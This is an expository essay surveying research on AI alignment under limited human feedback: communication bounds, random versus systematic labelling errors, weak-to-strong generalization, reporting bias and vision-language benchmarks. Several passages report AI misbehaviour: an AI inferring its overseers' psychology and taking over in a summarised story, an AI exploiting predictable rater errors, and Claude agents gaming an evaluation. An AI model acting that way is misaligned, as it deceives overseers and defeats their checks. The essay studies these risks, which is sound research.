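Two theoretical papers from 2026 estimate how much people would have to communicate for an AI to share their aims or pursue them safely. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N participants, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives, each with a value between 0 and 1. They have to continue until, with high probability, any two of them expect values that differ by at most ε. In the worst case, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of this many bits:

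M × N² × log₂(1/ε)

The bound holds even for participants who reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. But Nayebi proves only that the worst-case combination of objectives and starting beliefs needs this much communication, and the ones people actually have may need less. The formula also leaves out a constant factor.

If that factor is 1, one person and one AI can agree on a single objective to within 0.01 after about 27 bits, which an expert typist could enter in three seconds. For 1,000 people, one AI and 100 objectives, the total is about 670 million bits, or roughly 18 hours of typing per person. Doubling the number of participants quadruples the total, so Nayebi recommends that people settle on a short list of values first.

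Nayebi also proves stronger bounds for narrower classes of methods. If the participants' beliefs must end up no further apart than they began, the bound gains a term for the initial distance between them, which is at most 1 and so adds little. Other methods first reconcile everyone's beliefs across all possible states of the world, through messages that each shift beliefs only slightly. For these methods, the bound is multiplied by the number of states, which can be enormous. The factory's 1,000 machines, each sound or faulty, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but a manager and an AI who want to settle a repair policy have no reason to go through them all.

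Agreement is also a weaker goal than accuracy. If the AI simply adopts the manager's mistaken estimate, the two agree perfectly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an AI that maximises a fixed objective which scores only outcomes. The designers can't write down everything they care about, so the objective only approximates what they want. The paper gives a minimum for how much information about the designers' wishes the objective must contain if the AI's performance is to stay above a safety threshold:

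bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the attainability, which is roughly the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the value for the most attainable outcome. D depends on the safety threshold V and on U, the score that the AI would get by maximising an objective unrelated to the designers' wishes:

D = V × log₂(V/U) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − U))

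With V at 0.5 and U at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify about 1/p of them before one is likely to be attainable. If p is one in a million, the objective needs 4 million bits, or about 14 eight-hour days of typing. If p is one in a billion, it needs 38 years of such days. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be astronomical in practice.

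The proof assumes that the designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its environment, and that the AI then knows the environment and finds the best plan for its objective. It also assumes that what the designers value is unrelated to what is attainable. The strongest assumption is that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other.

People's wishes about different outcomes, however, are related. A manager who wants machine 417 repaired before it breaks almost certainly wants the same for machine 418, and the sentence "repair cracked machines first" specifies preferences over a vast number of outcomes. The real requirement is therefore probably much lower than the formula gives, though the paper provides no way to calculate it. The bound also falls to about 4 bits in the example above if there is even one outcome that the AI could reliably bring about in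 every environment.

The paper's other theorem is more encouraging. In this model, a system that acts at random does little harm, and the danger comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an objective with very little information can still make the AI more useful than a random system, provided its behaviour stays close enough to random. They also suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want as it works, which should greatly reduce how much people have to tell it, though they leave the proof to future work. An AI that can ask about the options in front of it doesn't need advance instructions for millions of outcomes that never become available.

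### What a better reasoner could extract

People may underestimate how much information a message contains. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a world where the average person is far cleverer than in ours and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived and form a grid, like a single frame of video. Another grid arrives ten years later, then another. From the first few, scientists work out that the grids show objects in a space with five dimensions, and they infer much of its physics. The senders are slow and rather dim, and hardly any time has passed for them. The humans eventually learn the senders' psychology, get access to their internet and take over.

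In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, because one bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by their probability), and a bit uncorrelated with something carries no information about it. But he argues that people are so far from this limit that its existence should not reassure them.

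Xing's response times are a small, real example of such overlooked information. In the factory, an AI might notice that the inspector takes longer over machines she is unsure about, or that she marks fewer faults just before lunch.

Critics object that many different physical laws would fit the same few frames. If the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and the apple starts to fall at the first, it has fallen about two centimetres by the third. Over that distance, a constant downward pull, Newton's law of gravity and general relativity predict positions that differ by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. No one could use the frames to choose between these laws, however intelligent they were. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list, perhaps below Newton's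 theory. But it would be there because it is mathematically simple. An AI that needs to know which law is true would have to make other observations.

Another objection is that a reasoner can find structure in a message without finding out what it means. In the story itself, the humans understand the physics of the grids thousands of years before they notice that the aliens are trying to teach them a word for "rock". Suppose the factory's database used the codes A and B, with 900 As and 100 Bs. An AI could discover that Bs are more common among old machines, but B might stand for "faulty", "recently serviced" or "due for replacement". To find out which, it would need a link to something it already understood, such as orders for spare parts that follow the Bs.

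Critics also point out that making up for a narrow channel depends heavily on strong prior knowledge. Yudkowsky's humans start with advanced mathematics, physics and computers, and they already know about projections from three dimensions to two. Jiang says ordinary conversation works in the same way. A short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only have to indicate which part is relevant. Zheng and Meister's example is the game of Twenty Questions, in which 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million things, but only if the guesser has heard of it.

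The story's channel is also wider than it seems. One grid has as many bits as an expert could type in about 15 eight-hour days. A complete set of "OK" and "faulty" entries for the factory has 1,000 bits, and the AI would need more than 4,000 sets to match one grid. The grids are highly redundant, so the real difference is smaller, but the story is still little evidence of what anyone could infer from "417: OK".

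### Bits received, prior knowledge and computation

Much of this dispute comes from treating three limits as one. An AI may fail because too few bits have reached it, because it lacks the background to interpret them, or because it can't do the necessary calculations.

In the example of the leaking machine, five yes-or-no answers were too few to pick out one of 1,000 candidates, and unlimited computing power would not change that. Five additional truthful answers would be enough. The original five would also be enough if the AI already knew that only the 30 newest machines have the type of seal that leaks.

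More computing helps when the data already determine the answer, as the rules of a game determine the best moves. For example, pressure readings from every pipe might be enough to locate a leak, but only after a calculation that would take an ordinary computer a century. A faster AI could find the leak with no further reports.

Computing power can also help an AI ask better questions. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' simulations, a program that chose words at random needed more than 2,000 labels to reach 75% accuracy, while one that calculated which words would be most informative needed about 1,300. For rankings of four words, the number fell from 315 to 196. These savings are useful but much smaller than the difference in speed between a computer and a person. An AI that thinks a million times faster than its user still has to wait for the user's answers. Xing notes that choosing questions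 well can't make up for a judge who isn't paying attention.

How much an AI can recover therefore depends on what it is trying to learn. It has an enormous amount of material about people in general. One trillion tokens of text, at four characters per token and one bit per character, hold about 4 trillion bits, ignoring duplicates. One person would need about 38,000 years of eight-hour days to type that much text, and OpenAI trains on several trillion tokens. An AI can learn from this record how printers fail, what users usually mean when they complain about them, and which repairs they tend to accept.

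The channel that tells an AI about one person's present situation is very narrow. "The printer is broken, fix it" has 29 characters, or about 29 bits by the same measure. The AI can use its prior knowledge to turn those bits into a good list of likely faults, and for a common fault its first guess will often be right. But if a colleague unplugged this printer ten minutes ago and told nobody, the AI has to ask the user to check the cable or find evidence of its own, such as the time the printer disconnected from the network.

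## Random errors and systematic errors

If each report carries little information, a system can make up for it by asking for more, but some of them will be wrong. How much the extra reports help depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Five inspectors and one blind spot

In poor light, the factory's inspector misjudges 20% of the machines, whether they are faulty or sound. Suppose the factory sends five such inspectors to every machine and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five misjudge the same machine:

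10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8%

If each inspector misjudges 200 of 1,000 machines and their errors are independent, the majority vote of eleven inspectors is wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if all the inspectors share a blind spot and misjudge the same 200 machines, the majority misjudges those 200 too, and the error rate stays at 20%.

Most groups probably make both random and systematic errors. Suppose all the inspectors misjudge the same 100 machines, and each also makes 100 independent errors on the other 900. A majority of five is then wrong about 11% of the machines, and adding more inspectors cannot bring this below 10%.

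*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws on survey research to treat labelling as a measurement with random and systematic errors. Many existing methods treat labelling errors as random or adversarial, but this paper traces them to ambiguous items, the habits of particular annotators and changes in the same annotator over time. Averaging labels across annotators can reduce errors that affect only one person, but it may not remove those caused by an ambiguous item, which can mislead the whole group.

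Agreement between reporters doesn't show whether their errors are random or systematic. Two inspectors will agree on about 82% of the machines if each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, but also if each is right only 80% of the time and half of their errors come from a shared cause, with the rest independent.

AI judges have the same problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more language models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Judges also favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Five AI judges may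 therefore be much less reliable together than five independent inspectors.

### Assuming the wrong error rate

The calculation that turned the inspector's 125 marks into an estimate of 100 faulty machines has a general form. If a share p of the machines are faulty and the inspector misjudges a share e of both kinds, the share she marks as faulty is q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

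If misses and false alarms have different rates, the AI subtracts the false-alarm rate from q and divides the result by one minus the sum of the two rates.

In poor light the inspector marks 26% of the machines. The estimate then depends heavily on the error rate that the AI assumes:

| Assumed error rate | Estimated share of faulty machines |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% (correct) | 10% |
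| 25% | 2% |
| 30% | −10% (impossible) |

An AI that assumes 10% will estimate that there are twice as many faulty machines as there are. More reports make the AI more confident in this wrong estimate, and the AI cannot detect the error from the reports. After 100 reports, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%, which still includes the true figure. After 1,000 reports the interval runs from 17% to 23%, and after 100,000 it runs from 19.7% to 20.3%.

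This is an instance of a general result in statistics. A Bayesian learner is misspecified if none of the models it considers is true. Under fairly mild conditions, as it receives more data, it converges on whichever of those models is closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of bits per report that a model's predictions lose compared with the best possible predictions.

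Suppose the AI assumes a 10% error rate and compares two hypotheses, that 10% of the machines are faulty (which is true) and that 20% are. Under its assumption, the true hypothesis predicts marks on 18% of machines and the false one predicts marks on 26%. The AI sees marks on 26%, so each report favours the false hypothesis by 0.028 bits on average. The odds for the false hypothesis are typically about 7 to 1 after 100 reports and more than 300 million to 1 after 1,000.

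An AI that assumed a 30% error rate would conclude that no machine is faulty, because that comes closest to fitting the data. But even with no faulty machines, a 30% error rate would produce 300 marks per 1,000 machines, and there are only 260. A routine check of the model's fit could detect this mistake, but not the mistake of assuming a 10% error rate, which fits the data perfectly.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove something similar for a strong model that learns a task from a weaker model's labels. In their framework, the strong model has to use biased weak labels to work out which hidden concept the task calls for. Training directly on these labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Another method shows the strong model some of the weak labels and has it write better ones, but the model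 generally still puts some probability on the wrong concepts. A third method converges on the right answer by mathematically undoing the distortion, but Somerstep and colleagues consider it idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

### Which errors a language model filters out

The text used to train language models often contains contradictory answers to the same question, and the models don't apply a correction formula to it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what models learn from such text by training small ones from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

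In one version, the errors were random. A solution might correctly reach 6x + 15 − 4x and then give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the solutions applied the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a given type, so the mistake was the same each time.

Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Other studies usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, which is misleading when errors vary. If a model spreads half its probability evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it.

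| Parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the training errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model modestly favored correct solutions, and its result on a separate set of problems was almost the same (59.4%). The figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the wrong one in the training text. The smaller models showed no preference on the main set, partly because they spread probability over answers that were absent from their training text. On the separate set, the preference appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

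Models of every size did not favor true solutions over those that followed a single false rule. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts get higher probability. When the lengths were matched, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

Frequency also had different effects for random and systematic errors. When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text. When a false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

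One experiment was an exception. Its false rule was also a single consistent rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct, but the models still favoured the truth (55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million). Krestnikov offers no explanation backed by measurements, so it is unclear which features of a false rule decide the outcome.

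Krestnikov has also withdrawn the explanation in the paper's title and now uses compression only as the motivation for the experiments. The explanation was that training favours whatever the model can describe most briefly. A false rule is as compact as a true one, but a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. If that were the reason, the correct share should rise when a false rule needs more stored numbers. Krestnikov increased the count of stored numbers from 1 to 64, and the correct share at 86 million parameters went from 55.6% to 51.3%. In a test that used up to ten false rules at once, it fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Scores on comparisons with a single wrong answer, which the paper's first version had relied on, rose sharply in both tests.

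Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% when the errors were unpredictable. It fell to 43–45% when one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than that wrong answer, and may just have been less sure of the correct one.

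These models are tiny by current standards, and the problems are artificial. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia text, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out the consistent falsehood there either, and someone could exploit this to plant one deliberately.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the reply from label noise

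Yudkowsky expects the same problem when people rate an AI's behaviour, with far worse consequences. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, quotes his argument in full. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their ratings will also predict their errors. An AI that learned the ratings perfectly would learn that it scores well where people misjudge its work, and Yudkowsky claims that maximising such ratings perfectly would kill the raters. A better learner wouldn't avoid the problem, because the errors are part of the best explanation of the ratings.

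Neural networks can learn from data with a huge number of wrong labels when the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then correct, compared with 10% by chance, yet the best network recognised 91% of new digits. The random labels were spread over all ten digits, so the correct label was still the most common one for each digit.

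This robustness takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, the network still did well when the errors favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by a small margin.

However, Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend only on which digit an image showed, not on other features of the image. Suppose annotators label every 7 with a crossbar as a 1. Most 7s may still have the right label, but the crossed ones never do, and a good network will learn to call them 1s. Cracks behind the guard plate are a similar case. The experiment addresses careless raters, but Yudkowsky's argument is about raters who are wrong about the same things every time.

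Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss. Wentworth replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. One of his everyday examples is a theme park visitor who spends 95% of the day in queues, but whose memory of the day is only about 30% queues.

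Optimisation makes such gaps matter more. If one repair plan in 1,000 hides cracks so well that inspectors give it a perfect score, an AI that picks plans at random will rarely choose it, but one that searches for the highest score will choose it every time. Tyre suggests that a trillion varied examples might leave no important gap for the AI to exploit. Wentworth thinks an AI could well learn the right concept from so many examples, but doubts that training on ratings would make it pursue that concept.

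### When a student surpasses its teacher

Neither argument predicts how much of a systematic error a real network will copy. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for an AI that is more capable than people. They report the result as the performance gap recovered:

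PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of zero.

With models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always beat their teachers. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student, but close to nothing with the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the task most like learning from human ratings. There they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

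The students also copied errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the teacher's mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student. This term helps only if the student's confident predictions are more accurate than the teacher's labels.

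*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains mathematically how a student can correct its teacher. As an analogy, suppose some faulty machines smoke, some rattle and some do both, and the teacher notices only smoke. It correctly labels the machines that do both, so the student can learn from them that rattling also indicates a fault. The student then recognises machines that only rattle, which the teacher could only guess at. Enough machines must show both signs for this to work. In simulations, training the student until it fitted every label brought its error back to about the teacher's level.

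Other theories assume the student has different advantages over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a training constraint that discourages complicated fits) and early stopping, and asks whether the student needs any such advantage. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that in simple networks learning one kind of pattern, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

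*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine what the student will learn. In the paper's model, the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The student beats its teacher if the part it filters out is larger than the error it would make even with correct labels. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where it can't represent the largest component of the teachers' error, and 6 in the world where it can.

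This result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, since a capable student can probably represent an error that is regular and easy to describe. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher. But the students in their experiments had limited data and brief training, and they did not copy many of their teachers' errors. How much a student copies therefore depends on choices developers can make. None of these experiments tests whether maximising flawed ratings would be lethal.

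### When the student copies its teacher or does worse

A student can also end up worse than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on ordinary photographs and then had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of the 19. People face a similar problem when they judge unfamiliar work, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine.

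Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse teachers that rely on misleading clues. A teacher may learn to tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most cows in its data stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. If exceptions, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's data and the student's, then in their model a student with enough labels always beats its teacher. If one set has more exceptions than the other, the student may fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain over the teacher tends to shrink with the square of the difference in how common they are. In their experiments, retraining the student only on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

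Across 12 pairs of teacher and student models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the teacher's. The mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike, so this advantage may shrink when one advanced model supervises another.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a model gets a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. If the reference is wrong, training reinforces the mistake only if the model sometimes produces that same wrong answer. Otherwise, the example is wasted. A typo in the answer key is therefore fairly harmless because the model is unlikely to reproduce it, but training can reinforce a misconception that the model shares with the people who wrote the key.

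Some models also cope better than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that models whose training reward rises slowly tend to generalise, while those that reach a high reward quickly have memorised the examples. Models were more likely to generalise if their written reasoning supported their answers before this training.

### Doing without the flawed labels

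If a model is already better at a task than the people who label its training data, developers might do better to ignore those labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this on a task at which language models are much better than people. Human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A method that used no human labels reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. The method looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

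However, the labels that fit together best need not be the true ones. In one of the same paper's tests, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method failed because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to that preference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also warns that the data may contain a feature that people can't detect and that is more salient to the model than truth. The method could then settle on labels that follow this feature, and those labels would be as consistent as Krestnikov's false rules.

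Recent progress on the standard test has been fast. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days recovering 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production, and Anthropic describes agents that gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways. The agents could also send their attempts to a server for scoring. Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires the correct answers, so each score gave the agents a little information about them. Developers won't have such scores for questions nobody can answer.

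Using several teachers doesn't remove the need for correct answers either. Jeon and colleagues' method learns how much weight to give each teacher, and it usually gives the most to the best one. But Li and Cai find that even with unlimited unlabelled examples, a student can learn from the teachers' disagreements only how their errors differ, not what error they share. They construct two worlds where each teacher gives the same answers in both, but the student should rely more on the first teacher in one world and on the second in the other.

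A few correct labels can resolve this uncertainty. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many ways of combining the teachers remain in doubt, not on the size of the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a program that predicts when a weak teacher is reliable, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be reliable. In the factory, getting correct labels would mean removing the guard plate from some of the machines that all five inspectors have passed.

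## What people leave out without meaning to

Even an inspector who never makes a mistake leaves most of what she sees out of her report. She won't mention that machine 417 has its guard plate, four feet and a working lamp, because her colleagues already assume it does, but an AI that has never seen a factory may not make that assumption.

### Why people omit the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this habit as a form of cooperation. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to what is relevant, and be clear and brief. They also expect one another to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, a rule Grice called the maxim of quantity. In his example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

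Listeners also draw conclusions when someone seems to break a maxim. If the inspector wrote "guard plate fitted" beside machine 417 and no other, her colleagues might suspect that the other plates were missing. Leaving out the obvious is therefore good practice when the reader shares the writer's background knowledge.

Unintentional omissions can mislead a learner that assumes things happen as often as people mention them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times and "breathed" 0.73 million times. The text described people as late 15 times as often as on time. It mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes.

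Rarity only partly explains what people report. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people also report unsurprising things they care about, such as deaths in a fire, and leave out unusual but trivial things, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. Reporting habits also differ between encyclopedias, novels and sports pages. A learner therefore can't undo reporting bias by applying one correction to every count.

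People sometimes imply the knowledge they leave out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A learner that accounts for when people bother to mention something can use exceptions like the unbroken glass to infer the rule.

Large language models seem to correct for some of what people leave out. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and a program that chose the colour most often paired with each object in books was right 36% of the time. Small language models did about the same. The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% after seeing five examples, and 81% on objects with a single typical colour.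 The book counts covered only short phrases, so the model may have found the right colours in longer passages.

The likelihood of an event is harder to learn from text than the colour of an object. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models recognise impossible events because text almost never describes them, but have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones because people write about unlikely events disproportionately often.

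### What image captions leave out

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so the images might be expected to supply what the text omits. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this for four kinds of information that Grice's maxims predict people will omit:

- **Position.** "A cat and a dog" is a more natural caption than "a cat left of a dog", which raises the question of whose left it is.
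- **Number.** "A group of cats" usually serves as well as "six cats" and saves the writer from counting.
- **Absence.** Nobody looks at a cat and a dog and writes "there are no parrots".
- **Time.** A photo of a boy throwing a ball rarely comes with the remark that the ball will fall afterwards.

They searched four bodies of text for keywords such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand and reduced the counts accordingly. LAION-2B has about two billion web images with the descriptions site owners gave them. Paid annotators wrote the COCO captions. The other two rows are the training data of the models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo.

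| Share of texts that mention | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why even two million captions, 0.1% of two billion, may not be enough. First, a black shoe and a black horse share a colour, so each example helps with the next, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Second, some models only have to learn which caption in a batch belongs to which image. If just one image in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the model can match it to its caption without using "left of".

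### How the models did

The tests were multiple-choice, except that the generative models answered the counting test with a number. The position test used 412 photos of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test used 507 images with two to ten objects. The absence test used 800 images, and models had to choose the one true caption from four like "a photo of a chair that is not red". The time test used 200 images, and models had to decide whether each showed the moment before or after an event. People scored an estimated 100% on all four tests.

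| Percentage correct | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

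OpenCLIP, which was trained only on LAION, scored below chance on absence because it ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions said that something in the picture was absent, and the model tended to choose those. The open-source models scored on average 54 points below people. The study also covered LLaVA-1.6, two Qwen models, Claude 3 Haiku and two versions of Gemini 1.5, so it included no models newer than 2024.

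Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would help by comparing 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of images available (80 million to two billion) and length of training. More computing improved counting, but if the trend held, matching human performance would take several more orders of magnitude of computing. More computing barely helped with absence and didn't help with position or time. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

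The paper's title claims more than these results support. The scaling trends come from one family of models, and Kamath and colleagues accept that such trends can break at much larger sizes. Position scores for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when the model roughly doubled in size. OpenAI o1 came close to human performance on position and time, but its training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can say whether this was due to scale, specially collected data or step-by-step reasoning.

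Researchers also disagree about why models have trouble with "not". *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the trouble comes from the way models compare images with text, not just from a shortage of examples. The two explanations are compatible, since even many examples would not help if the training task let the model ignore the word.

### Asking for the missing information

If people omit these things only because nobody asked for them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photos under one of four sets of instructions. The first three sets came from existing datasets, and two of those, LLaVA-1.5's and PixMo's (PixMo is part of Molmo's training data), already asked for counts and positions. The last set asked for all four kinds of information.

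| Captions out of 100 that mention | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 instructions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo instructions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Instructions asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can clearly describe absence and time when asked, but asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. When annotators had to write at least 50 words per caption, they mentioned positions and numbers about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions included absence or time.

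Having a model write the captions worked less well. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text and was told to include counts and positions, but many of the counts and positions it added were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

The effect on a trained model was modest. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they raised the share of counting examples to the same 39% using an existing dataset. After further training on about 26,000 examples, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.4% on counting, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data, a difference of about 19 images out of 507. This suggests that more counting examples help, but it doesn't show that better instructions would close the gap.

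In the factory, people filling in an open comment box will rarely tell the AI that a machine has no guard plate, but they probably will if the form includes a question such as "Which parts are missing?"

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models count well when a picture looks as expected, but much less well when it doesn't. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of images. One image in each pair was ordinary, and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

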